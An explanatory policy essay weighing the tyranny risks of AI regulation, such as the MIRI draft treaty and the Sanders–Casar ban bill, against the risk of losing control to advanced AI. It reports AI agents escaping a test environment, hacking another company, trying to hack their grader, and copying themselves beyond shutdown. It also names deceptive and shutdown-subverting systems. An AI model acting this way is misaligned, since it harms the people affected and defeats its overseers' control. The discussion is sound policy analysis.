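# Weighing the risk of tyranny from AI regulation against the risk of losing control to advanced AI

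## The two risks and why they pull against each other

Arguments over how strictly governments should regulate advanced AI often depend on how two dangers compare. One is that humans lose control of AI systems much more capable than themselves. The other is that the powers a government would need to prevent this end up keeping a tyranny in place. Several large companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The more seriously one takes the danger of losing control, the stronger the case for stopping them looks.

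The dilemma is easiest to see with a worldwide ban on building superintelligence. To enforce it, an authority would have to know who owns large stocks of AI chips and what they run on them. It would also have to be able to close data centres whose owners refuse to cooperate and put pressure on countries that never agreed to the ban. An authority that can do all this may also be strong enough to rule people without their consent. A weaker one would be less of a threat, but it might well fail to enforce the ban. More surveillance and enforcement should make a runaway AI less likely, but they would also help anyone who wants to rule unopposed.

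### What the terms mean

Tyranny is rule by a person or group that the people cannot remove and that neither law nor rights restrain. The Khmer Rouge, for example, murdered about a quarter of Cambodia's population in four years, according to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that researches which careers do the most good. Their rule ended after they lost a war.

Lock-in occurs when a state of affairs, such as a regime or a set of goals in power, becomes extremely hard to reverse for a very long time. The Khmer Rouge never achieved it, but a dictator who put an AI system with fixed goals in charge of the army and the police might, since the system would not die and its goals need not drift. Stable totalitarianism is a regime that demands the complete subservience of the whole population and lasts for many centuries or forever. No such regime has ever existed. The Nazis held Germany for 12 years. The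 Kim dynasty had ruled North Korea for 76 years when 80,000 Hours wrote about it, and would qualify if it were still in power in the year 4000.

Loss of control is a condition in which humans can no longer correct or stop AI systems that determine what happens to them. For example, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) might copy themselves onto so many computers that no government could shut them down, while banks and hospitals still depended on those computers. Some researchers use the term more broadly. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) say that most people who write about losing control never explain what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, control comes in degrees, and people can lose some of it to ordinary AI without any AI gaining control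 of anything. That seems right, but only the most extreme losses of control belong in a comparison with tyranny. Chin and colleagues also mention an earlier proposal to classify cases by severity and persistence. The same two measures work for regimes. The Khmer Rouge regime, for example, was about as severe as a regime can be, but it did not last long.

Misalignment is an AI system pursuing goals that its makers and users did not intend. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents got out of a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, recounts that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Nobody was hurt and the damage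 was small. Misalignment can cause loss of control, but one can occur without the other. After the attack, people at OpenAI could still change their models or switch them off.

### Harms that people can undo and harms that they cannot

Weighing a harm means considering whether anyone can undo it, as well as its size and likelihood. A permanent harm affects every later generation, so even a small chance of one can outweigh a large chance of a temporary harm. A permanent mistake may also leave people no chance to apply what they learned from it, as they could after a temporary one.

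If a licensing law is far too strict, it delays new medicines, and some people die who would have lived. Amodei's own father died of a disease for which a cure arrived just a few years later. Those deaths are irreversible, but the legislature can repeal the law, and research then resumes on roughly the course it would have taken, some years late. A legislature could not reverse a takeover by a superintelligence.

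The irreversibility of losing control to AI is a strong argument for restriction if regulation has only its ordinary downsides. The argument is much weaker against the fear of tyranny, because a permanent tyranny is irreversible too. 80,000 Hours considers stable totalitarianism as bad as extinction, or possibly worse. Anyone who wants to be cautious therefore still has to work out whether restriction is the safer choice.

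### Four ways to end up in disaster

Either danger can come about with a restriction (any binding limit on building or using advanced AI) or without one.

| | Lasting tyranny | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| **With a restriction** | Someone captures the body that enforces the limits and uses its powers to stay in charge | Only careful developers obey; others build dangerous systems in secret or abroad, or everyone rushes ahead when the limits lapse |
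| **Without a restriction** | A ruler or a company uses AI in place of soldiers and officials, and no longer needs many people's cooperation | Companies race, AI helps to build its own successors, and misaligned systems get beyond anyone's power to stop |

80,000 Hours describes how countries could give an international institution real powers to manage dangerous technologies, only for a totalitarian movement to take it over from inside, as such movements have taken over democracies. Foreign armies ended several totalitarian regimes in the last century, but no rival state would remain outside this one to fight it.

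A restriction could also lead to loss of control, though it is less obvious how. Suppose governments forbid large training runs for some years while chips keep getting faster and cheaper. When the ban ends or collapses, companies can train models far larger than any that researchers have studied. Progress that would have come in small steps, with time to find the faults at each one, then comes in a single jump. Scott Alexander explains this problem, known as compute overhang, in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a review of a 2023 debate about pausing AI. Nora Belrose, who argued against a pause in that debate, added that it would push work into illegal labs and into countries that had not paused, and that both would care less about safety. David Manheim, on the other side, pointed to the bans on ozone-destroying chemicals and on human cloning, which have worked. The strength of Belrose's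 objection therefore depends a good deal on how well a pause is enforced, and better enforcement brings back the worry about who controls the enforcers.

Quintin Pope, another participant, was mainly concerned that tyranny could arise without any restrictions on AI. He thought that AI centralises power by default, because AI systems may make more loyal underlings than humans do and let people turn money and political power into intelligence more efficiently than before. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted in Willison (2026), similarly complains that Anthropic uses its best model for its own frontier research while keeping others from doing the same.

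Without a restriction, the risk is loss of control. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm as misaligned as OpenAI's but more capable could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

None of the four looks absurd, so showing that one of the dangers is real settles little. A policy should be judged by how much it changes each risk compared with the alternative. Whether reducing one risk increases the other depends on the policy. Many restrictions would make loss of control less likely but tyranny more likely, and these pose the real dilemma. A badly enforced ban could make both more likely. Requiring companies to admit outside inspectors might reduce both, since inspectors could notice a misaligned model or an executive planning to use AI to seize power.

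### The debate from 2008 to 2026

In 2008 the economist Bryan Caplan warned that fear of global catastrophes could drive governments towards totalitarianism. In 2019 the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the opposite possibility, a "vulnerable world" in which only very strong policing and global governance can prevent disaster. Both concerns came up in the debate over AI in 2023, when thousands of people signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause on the largest AI experiments. Some months later Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism hosted the debate that Alexander reviewed, in which everyone thought AI dangerous but disagreed on whether a pause would make things better or worse. By 2026 legislators had taken up the issue. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence in the United States on 3 September, and Alex Sobel introduced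 one in the British parliament on 8 September. On 12 September Amodei called on the industry to slow down.

One of Amodei's reasons was the attack on Hugging Face. The other was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Amodei thought the pause proposals of 2023 had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for anyone to learn much about the dangers from them. Belrose had similarly argued against a pause, saying that alignment researchers need advanced models to experiment on. Amodei thought that by 2026 researchers had such models, and that an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk.

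The proposal has three steps. First, companies with the most capable models would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic immediately committed to doing. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government help because antitrust law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* argues that a speed limit on AI self-improvement would be hard to verify. Amodei's model for it is SALT, the American–Soviet arms talks, but SALT capped missiles, which satellites can count. A data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. If that is right, a speed limit would require inspectors inside data centres in every country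 that signs, which again raises the question of how much power to give them.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called stopping or pausing AI infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build it first. Fear of tyranny thus limits how much restriction Amodei will support, although the tyranny feared here is foreign.

Rival company heads Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed almost immediately with Amodei's call for a slowdown, as Singh reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (2026). Nearly 1,400 employees of frontier companies also supported it, according to The American Conservative's *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?*. President Trump disagreed. In posts collected in Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres*, he called the idea of AI taking over the world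 a hoax and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. That would hardly reassure anyone worried about tyranny, since it makes one officeholder's judgement the entire safeguard. At the end of September, the leading companies adopted a White House accord with internal controls and voluntary outside audits. Townhall's *Trump Smashes the 'Paced' Frontier AI Race* (2026) welcomed this outcome, arguing that a slowdown would have frozen competition and propped up a duopoly. China's state-run Global Times saw the call for a slowdown as an attempt to preserve American dominance, as Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

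Among those who mainly fear loss of control, Andrea Miotti argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that slowing down does nothing about the threat and only a worldwide ban would address it. Zvi Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), Gary Marcus opposes a permanent ban but wants an AI agency and would accept a temporary pause, perhaps of several years.

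Belrose, who is more afraid of the restriction, thought a treaty strict enough to succeed would involve some degree of global tyranny. Matthew Barnett expected a pause to drag on and need increasingly draconian pressure to sustain it. Blaze Media's *Bern notice* treats the dangers of AI as serious but expresses concern that politics would corrupt a federal agency with the power to decide which systems may proceed.

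Others distrust the companies most. Dave Karpf, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), compares evaluators who depend on the industry to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron, and argues that such monitoring works only when a government backs it. Gabriela Ramos, formerly of UNESCO, wants a public oversight institution for much the same reason. Both would rely on state power, which Belrose considers a large part of the problem.

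Alexander put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20% and thought it silly to worry about a world dictatorship, because global treaties usually fail by going unsigned or by not working. That is a fair point about treaties, but it applies less to a national agency, which can have real powers from its first day. 80,000 Hours ranks stable totalitarianism somewhat below its most pressing problems, because the path to it involves several unlikely steps, and admits it doesn't know how to weigh the two risks against each other.

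After the 2023 debate, Manheim was convinced that the great majority of the disagreement was about predictions rather than values. If so, it should help to take the predictions one at a time. The first step is to specify the policies being considered. The next is to trace how a restriction could lead to lasting tyranny, and how unrestricted AI could lead to either tyranny or loss of control. The third is to judge how bad each outcome would be and how long it would last. Until those steps are done, there is little point in estimating the risks, finding where they break even, or choosing a decision rule for such unreliable estimates. The last two steps are to decide how long a restriction should run and to design it so that it lowers both risks.

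## Step 1: Say exactly which policies are being compared

AI regulation covers too many policies to have a single level of risk. A law that makes AI companies report accidents is regulation, and so is a treaty that lets foreign inspectors stop a university from training a model. A would-be tyrant would gain little from accident reports but could gain a lot from the power to decide who may train a model. Someone who says that AI regulation leads to tyranny probably has something like the treaty in mind, and someone who finds this paranoid may be thinking of accident reports, so they may not disagree yet.

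Arguing about actual documents helps because their clauses give particular powers to particular people. Few of the documents available in late 2026 are in force, and most would change a good deal before anyone adopted them, but they are still easier to assess than regulation in general.

### Four options

One option is for a government to make no new binding rules, which is roughly the US federal government's position. President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that the administration would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The closest thing to a written version of this policy is an executive order Trump signed in June 2026. It created a voluntary process for developers of frontier AI (the most capable models) to share their models with the government before releasing them to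 the public, as ExecutiveGov reports in *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Some laws would still apply to AI under this option, since hacking and fraud are already crimes and some states have AI laws of their own.

Disclosure and testing duties are a step stricter. Companies have to explain how they manage the worst dangers, report serious incidents and let outsiders check their work, but they still decide for themselves what to build and release. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, comes close to this. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* lists "frontier AI framework", "critical safety incident" and "independent verification organization" among its defined terms. The bill was still a draft in July, when Bullock (2026), in *Congress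 Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far. But Bullock thought it would do more harm than good as written, because it would override state AI laws on a large scale. A description of the draft therefore needs to include the state duties it would remove as well as the duties it would add.

Under licensing by a national agency, a company must get officials' permission before it builds or releases an advanced model. American legislators have proposed several versions, with different agencies in charge. A Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, falls between testing and licensing. It would set up an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy, forbid developers from deploying models unless they comply with its requirements, and fine violators at least $1 million a day. An earlier bill, *To establish the Artificial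 Intelligence Safety Review Office*, would have put the Department of Commerce in charge. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar announced in September, would create a new department and is by far the strictest of these bills. It would also impose a pause and a permanent ban, so it is partly a national moratorium.

An international moratorium halts some AI development in every country that signs, and perhaps in others too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed proposal and contains a full draft treaty with commentary. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. No government has adopted the treaty, and Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for it does not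 yet exist.

### The MIRI draft agreement

The draft has 15 articles and borrows heavily from nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Article II defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can reliably predict before training whether a new model will meet that definition, so the working limits apply to training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

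Article IV bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in August 2025, took about three times that. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP. Runs below 10^22 need no permission. For anything between 10^22 and 10^24, the developer must hand over all its training code and data in advance, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written approval from an American inspector and a Chinese one, both physically present. If a university in Brazil wanted to train a model with 10^23 FLOP, either inspector could refuse. Brazil's government could dispute the refusal, but the body hearing the dispute would initially consist of the United States and China.

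Article V requires any group of connected chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be moved to a site that inspectors can monitor. Governments have 120 days to find and move the chips, though private owners still own them and can use them remotely. Scher and colleagues chose the threshold to fit the compute limits. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so breaking the ban would be impractical for anyone with too few chips to be monitored.

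Monitoring can include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power use and devices that switch chips off remotely. If inspectors can't be sure what the chips are doing, the owner has to turn them off. Article VI extends the tracking to chip factories, and by default, countries outside the agreement can't buy AI chips.

Limits on compute become less effective if algorithms keep improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, in a little over four years 10^22 FLOP would achieve what takes 10^24 today, because 3^4.2 is about 100. Sixteen H100s could then do in a week what the treaty was supposed to forbid, and inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters, eventually including home computers.

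Articles VIII and IX therefore also restrict research into better ways of training general-purpose AI, methods of training on scattered chips, and more efficient chip designs. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, remains legal. If the treaty's technical staff classify research as prohibited, the ban also covers funding, teaching and publishing it. American and Chinese officials may interview researchers in neighbouring fields and keep track of where they work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, so this monitoring looks feasible. But they also call restricting research "normally a bad idea".

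Article III sets out who governs the system. The Executive Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and acts only by consensus. It appoints a Director-General for a four-year term, renewable once, to head a technical body that oversees training, chips and research. If delay would be dangerous, the Director-General can immediately change the compute thresholds, the permitted cluster size or the boundaries of restricted research. Such a change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it.

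The consensus rule matters most when China or the United States is under suspicion. Members can request a surprise inspection, which must begin within 24 hours once the Council calls for it, but either power can block an inspection on its own territory by withholding its vote. Each could still monitor the other with its own spies and satellites, but other members would depend much more on the Council.

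The power to use force is less centralised. Under Article XII, any member country with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence may act against them, even in a country that never signed. Except in emergencies, it must first try other means, such as sanctions. It may then sabotage or seize chips, or bomb a data centre, but may do no more than necessary. The Council reviews the action afterwards, and because it decides by consensus, a Council member could apparently veto a finding against itself.

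The agreement has no end date. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have a record of solving problems over many years, experts agree on how to align a superintelligence, and a few other conditions hold, but the articles include none of these conditions. The Council can amend the treaty by consensus, without a vote of the other members. A country may withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it must first give up or disable its large chip clusters. Others may still attack it if it later tries to build superintelligence.

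### The Sanders–Casar bill

Sanders and Casar changed the central definition in their proposed ban within three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their one-page summary for the announcement on 3 September, defined superintelligence as any AI able to "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. The bill they released on 23 September covers only systems that exceed human performance in most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity. The earlier wording would ban a model about as good as a competent professional at many kinds of office work, but the later wording would allow it. Some models on sale in 2026 arguably already meet the earlier definition.

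The bill would also pause work on advanced AI, meaning systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, as Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. That threshold is ten times the limit in the MIRI draft. Training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24 operations, so the MIRI draft would forbid training a similar model, but the pause would not. The pause would begin immediately and, with no set end date, last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has issued clear rules. A president could therefore prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or shorten it by quickly filling them with people who write lax rules.

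From then on, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A board of scientists would advise the department. Officials would monitor frontier systems at every stage, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence.

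It is less clear how the bill would treat systems that are dangerous but not superintelligent. In a press release on 3 September, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office listed systems that can subvert shutdown commands among those the bill would ban. Under the one-page summary, officials would instead have that ability removed. Casar later described a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which Roll Call lists as the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify their own functions. Stan, working from the official section-by-section summary, describes self-modification as a warning sign. Existing models can deceive people, so a strict ban on that capacity could remove much of what is now on the market, whereas a list of warning signs would let officials decide case by case.

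Individuals who break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty that the sponsors compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face what the bill calls the corporate death penalty, which would force them to dissolve and permanently stop doing business, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. Abroad, the bill would rely on export controls and diplomacy, with instructions to seek international agreements against superintelligence.

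The bill had no number when Roll Call described it, and it was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). If it doesn't pass before that Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Five facts to record about each power

Five facts are enough to describe most of the powers in these texts: whom the authority watches, who decides, how much discretion they have, who can overrule them and when the power ends. Step 2 covers whether anyone would abuse such a power, which is hard to discuss without these facts.

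| | No new binding rules (June 2026 order) | Disclosure and testing duties (as in the Great American AI Act draft) | National licensing (Sanders–Casar bill) | International moratorium (MIRI draft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Whom the authority watches** | Developers that volunteer | Frontier developers | Developers of advanced AI, at every stage | Developers, owners of large chip clusters, chip factories and some researchers |
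| **Who decides whether a model goes ahead** | The company | The company | The Department of Artificial Intelligence | American and Chinese inspectors, within limits that the technical body and Council set |
| **How much discretion they have** | Officials have none over release | Officials have some, over whether a company has done enough about catastrophic risk | A lot, since the department writes the rules and grants the charters | A lot, since the technical body can change thresholds and redefine restricted research |
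| **Who can overrule them** | There is no official decision to overrule | Courts and Congress | The president, courts and Congress | Any Council member can veto the technical body; there is no court |
| **When the power ends** | When a president revokes the order | When Congress repeals the law | The pause ends when the department is ready; the ban and the department last until Congress repeals them | No end date |

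The two strict texts differ most in the last two rows. Congress could abolish the Department of Artificial Intelligence with an ordinary law, though it might need enough votes to override a veto if the president wanted to keep the department. Under the MIRI draft, neither the United States nor China can permanently tighten the rules without the other's agreement. This is a real check, but loosening the rules also requires both to agree, so if either country wanted to keep the moratorium for its own reasons, it could block every proposal to end it.

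A bill can make the end of a restriction depend on a legislative vote. In March 2026 Sanders introduced a separate bill, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), whose moratorium would last until legislation to protect the public from AI becomes law. The September bill instead leaves the end of its pause to the people who staff a department and write its rules.

The column for no new binding rules looks almost empty because it describes only what officials can do. Under this option, a company that builds a very capable model also has power. Its chief executive has wide discretion over decisions. The board may be able to overrule the chief executive, but the public usually can't, and the company's power has no end date. Leaving this out would make the option look safer than it is.

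### Comparing like with like

Even with the options written down, it is easy to compare the best version of one with a realistic version of another. People on both sides do this, usually without noticing.

Scher and colleagues come close to comparing a flawed unrestricted world with an agreement that works as intended when they answer the objection that their agreement would enable authoritarianism. They write that without the agreement, a private company would probably build superintelligence, and perhaps one to ten people would control it, with few ways to prevent permanent authoritarian rule. They argue that the agreement would prevent this and allow time to set up better institutions. They admit that governments could misuse the monitoring, but reply that safeguards are likely to be available. However, their draft would have each country give an agency power to punish researchers, and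 would mostly leave it to that country to restrain the agency. They may well be right that the unrestricted world is worse, but their argument would be stronger if they compared it with an agreement that could also go wrong.

Trump makes the opposite mistake. In his speech to the United Nations, he said that whoever wins superintelligence wins, that America leads China by a lot, and that calls for restriction are a "globalist scheme to control" AI. He compares a race that goes well, in which America comes first and apparently keeps control of the superintelligence, with only the most sinister form of restriction.

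Another version of the error is to treat a national law as if it applied worldwide. In 2025 Scher and colleagues guessed that an American pause might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Casar has acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, object to a domestic pause without an international agreement. The Sanders–Casar bill would direct American officials to seek such an agreement, but it can't make China sign. Supporters make this error when they credit the bill with the benefits of a worldwide ban, as do opponents who blame it for the dangers of a world government.

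One remedy is to describe every option twice, as its supporters intend it and with failures that could plausibly happen.

| | As intended | With plausible failures |
|---|---|---|
| **No new binding rules** | Companies share their models before release and fix the faults that officials find | A company skips the process to stay ahead of a rival |
| **Disclosure and testing duties** | Companies report honestly, and outsiders find dangers in time | Everyone learns of a danger, but nobody has the power to stop the release |
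| **National licensing** | The department stops dangerous models and quickly approves safe ones | The industry wins over the department, or the pause drags on while foreign companies continue |
| **International moratorium** | Every important country joins and obeys | Some countries stay out, a secret project goes unnoticed, or a government uses the monitoring against its opponents |

A fair comparison uses entries from only one column. The right-hand column usually matters more for a decision, but the left-hand one helps readers drop options early that look bad even when everything goes well.

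The description also has to fit the date when the policy would start. The 2025 MIRI draft assumes that people can safely keep running existing models so long as nobody trains much better ones. Scher and colleagues warned that this would change once AI could do a large part of AI research. Inspectors would then have to check what people use models for as well as how they train them, which would take more invasive measures. By September 2026, Amodei was reporting that AI was helping to build its successors. A moratorium that began now would therefore probably require monitoring more people, and more closely, than the 2025 draft provides for.

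## Step 2: Trace how a restriction could become a lasting tyranny

A restriction on AI could not become a lasting tyranny all at once. Roughly five things would have to happen:

1. Legislators or treaty negotiators give an authority exceptional powers to prevent a catastrophe.
2. The authority extends its monitoring to more and more people and machines.
3. Someone who mainly wants power gets control of the authority.
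4. The new rulers disable the courts, elections and rival states that could remove them.
5. They keep advanced AI for themselves and use it to stay in charge.

Any of these steps can fail to happen even after the earlier ones have. If each had an even chance at that point, the whole chain would happen only 3% of the time. But the steps aren't independent, since a politician who hopes to rule unopposed has a reason to push for all of them. Such a politician could also use terrorism or a war as the excuse, so only the extra help a restriction gives should count against it. A duty to report accidents gives almost none, so the chain mainly matters for licensing and for an international moratorium.

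### Why people might grant the powers

Some people would accept very intrusive policing because they think nothing less could prevent a catastrophe. The best-known version of this argument is Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis. Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. A white ball is a technology that does a lot of good, and a black ball is one that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn a black ball yet, but it keeps inventing things and can't uninvent them.

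The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, which is roughly the present one, governments can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, nothing reliably stops governments from harming each other, and people's motives vary so much that almost any act will appeal to someone. Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in global economic output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

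If anyone could make a virus at home that would kill billions, for example, the police would have to stop every attempt in advance. Bostrom imagines a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a device that constantly records sound and video, software looks for suspicious activity, and officers step in when it finds some. Bostrom claims only that the chance that the world is vulnerable gives some reason to strengthen surveillance and global governance, in rough proportion to how likely that is, though critics sometimes treat the panopticon as a recommendation. The dangers of strengthening them, which Bostrom also discusses, could still outweigh that reason.

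*The Case for Tyranny* (2020), by the philosopher Michael Huemer, makes a similar argument, which he presents as the one objection to libertarianism that seems hard to answer. Technologies tend to become more powerful and cheaper to use, and people can misuse almost any of them. If that continues for long enough, a single person will be able to destroy everything cheaply, and among 8 billion people someone will do it. Governments could tightly control the most dangerous technologies, but Huemer doubts they could foresee them all. Engineers could build defences, but destroying things is usually cheaper than protecting them. The remaining option is to monitor everyone at all times, especially government officials. Huemer hopes for a better alternative and asks readers to suggest one. Despite its title, the essay doesn't defend concentration camps or bans on criticising the government.

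Huemer's case rests on how many people could live in the future. Another million years of human life would mean about 100 trillion more people, so a one-in-a-million chance of extinction carries an expected loss of 100 million lives. But if monitoring everyone has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a permanent tyranny that ruins those 100 trillion lives, the expected harm is just as great, and the size of the stakes alone can't settle the matter.

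AI doesn't yet fit the worst case that Bostrom and Huemer describe. Frontier training still takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, so governments can try to control a few companies long before they consider watching everyone. These first powers are easier to grant because they look modest. Legislators may also grant them for a short time and then extend them, as Barnett suggests in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, citing Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear energy.

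### Why the monitoring might spread

The economist Robin Hanson (2026) argues in *AI Pause Regs Look Risky* that an authority that began by regulating a few frontier companies would have to keep expanding quickly, with no obvious limit, just to do the same job. Hanson estimates that the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year for four years, with a plausible range of threefold to thirtyfold. At the tenfold rate, work that costs $1 million today would cost $1,000 in three years. Many more companies and countries could then afford AI that only a few can afford now, and regulators would have to watch all of them to keep controlling AI of a given power.

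A regulator could instead control only the most powerful systems of the day and let everyone else catch up to last year's. Hanson thinks this wouldn't help much if the regulator is holding back the leaders, because the others would keep advancing until many of them reached the limit and needed supervision too. It is also unclear which systems the rules would cover. Future AI may not be built like present AI, and a law against "systems with powerful ways to help people do things" could cover most software. Hanson adds that agencies often expand even when neither technology nor public opinion is changing.

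Inspecting AI chips would be more intrusive than inspecting nuclear materials, though supporters of chip controls often compare the two. Large quantities of uranium are used mainly to make bombs and electricity, so inspectors can watch the reactors and enrichment plants and ignore everyone who uses the electricity. AI chips are more like the electricity, because the same chips can be used to train a dangerous model, search for a new drug or answer a hospital's emails. To find out which, an inspector has to learn something about the work and the people doing it. A regime that controlled chips strictly enough could therefore end up watching a large part of the economy.

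Under the MIRI draft, the rules would initially apply only to clusters worth about $500,000 or more, so nobody would have to register a gaming computer or a small company's server. People who rent time on larger clusters would still be affected. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuing physical access to the chips at first, because methods for remotely checking how chips are used are still at an early stage. They hope better devices will later allow fewer inspections, which could make the monitoring less intrusive.

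Scher and colleagues also have an answer to Hanson. The draft restricts research into cheaper training so that the threshold can stay where it is. This is the best argument that a long ban needs no police state. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research, and authorities could keep track of them through interviews, whistleblower programmes and ordinary intelligence work. Everyone else could carry on as before. Scher and colleagues would rather restrict a small profession than let progress continue until home computers become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor all the computers then, and think it would be wrong to try.

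The weak point is the research ban, which has to work nearly all the time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, reduced the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of normal progress. If one discovery of that size leaked, the threshold would be far too high. The authority would have to lower it and inspect many more owners of computers. The count of researchers is also based on the assumption that humans do the research. If someone with access to a good model could do it too, the list of people to watch would be much longer.

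*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) defines restricted research as whatever an international agreement prohibits, for instance because it makes AI more capable or threatens the verification system. It leaves open where the boundaries should lie, which is reasonable in a paper about checking compliance, but in practice whoever draws them decides how many scientists the authorities watch. The physicist Steven Koonin (2026), of the Hoover Institution, thinks that regulating domestic use of AI is broadly feasible and already happening, but that verification makes limits on frontier development fundamentally different from earlier controls on technologies with both civilian and military uses.

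### Nuclear controls without a world government

Belrose and Hanson both think global enforcement is itself a danger. Belrose fears that the institutions needed to enforce a worldwide pause could lead to permanent tyranny. Hanson says that even fairly mild regulation would in effect require a world government, because most existing global regulators can only scold or nudge.

Nuclear weapons are a counterexample. Countries can evidently enforce a strict rule about one technology without handing over the rest of their powers. For more than half a century, a treaty, an inspection agency, export controls and pressure from the great powers have kept the number of nuclear-armed countries down to nine, without a world government. The International Atomic Energy Agency has inspectors but no army, and it can't collect taxes or run courts. Most of the burden falls on governments and the nuclear industry,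 and ordinary people hardly notice it.

Still, AI would be harder to control than nuclear weapons. Few people can get hold of enriched uranium, and enriching it doesn't become ten times cheaper every year. The world has also survived serious failures of the nuclear system, such as North Korea leaving the treaty and building a bomb. Scher and colleagues think that anyone who builds superintelligence would threaten everyone. If they are right, an AI agreement can't tolerate even one such failure, so its members would need better intelligence-gathering and more willingness to use force than the nuclear powers have shown. The nuclear example therefore makes a world government look less necessary than Hanson suggests, but it doesn't show that a system like the existing nuclear one would be strict enough for AI.

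### How someone could take over the authority

The authority could become dangerous even if its officials mean well. Officials who sincerely believe they are preventing extinction could see a campaign to abolish their agency as a threat to human survival. They would then feel justified in monitoring the campaigners, and perhaps in keeping them out of office. Any group that wants to prevent a catastrophe for a very long time has to stay in power that long, and many of the things that help it do so, such as silencing critics and blaming unpopular minorities, have little to do with the catastrophe.

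People who only pretend to care about AI safety would also want to run an office that can inspect any data centre, question any AI researcher and close any AI company, because those powers would be very useful for other purposes. The danger is greater in a country whose democracy is already weakening, because the person most likely to take over the powers may already be there when they are created.

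Bostrom writes that effective global governance would make some coordination problems trivial, since it could simply prohibit every state from using a destructive technology. But a government that can solve a problem may not want to. Governments have always been able to end wasteful farm subsidies, for example, and nearly all of them keep paying, because farmers care about the subsidies much more than other voters do. A world authority would face similar pressure from interest groups, and there would be no better-run government elsewhere to make it look bad.

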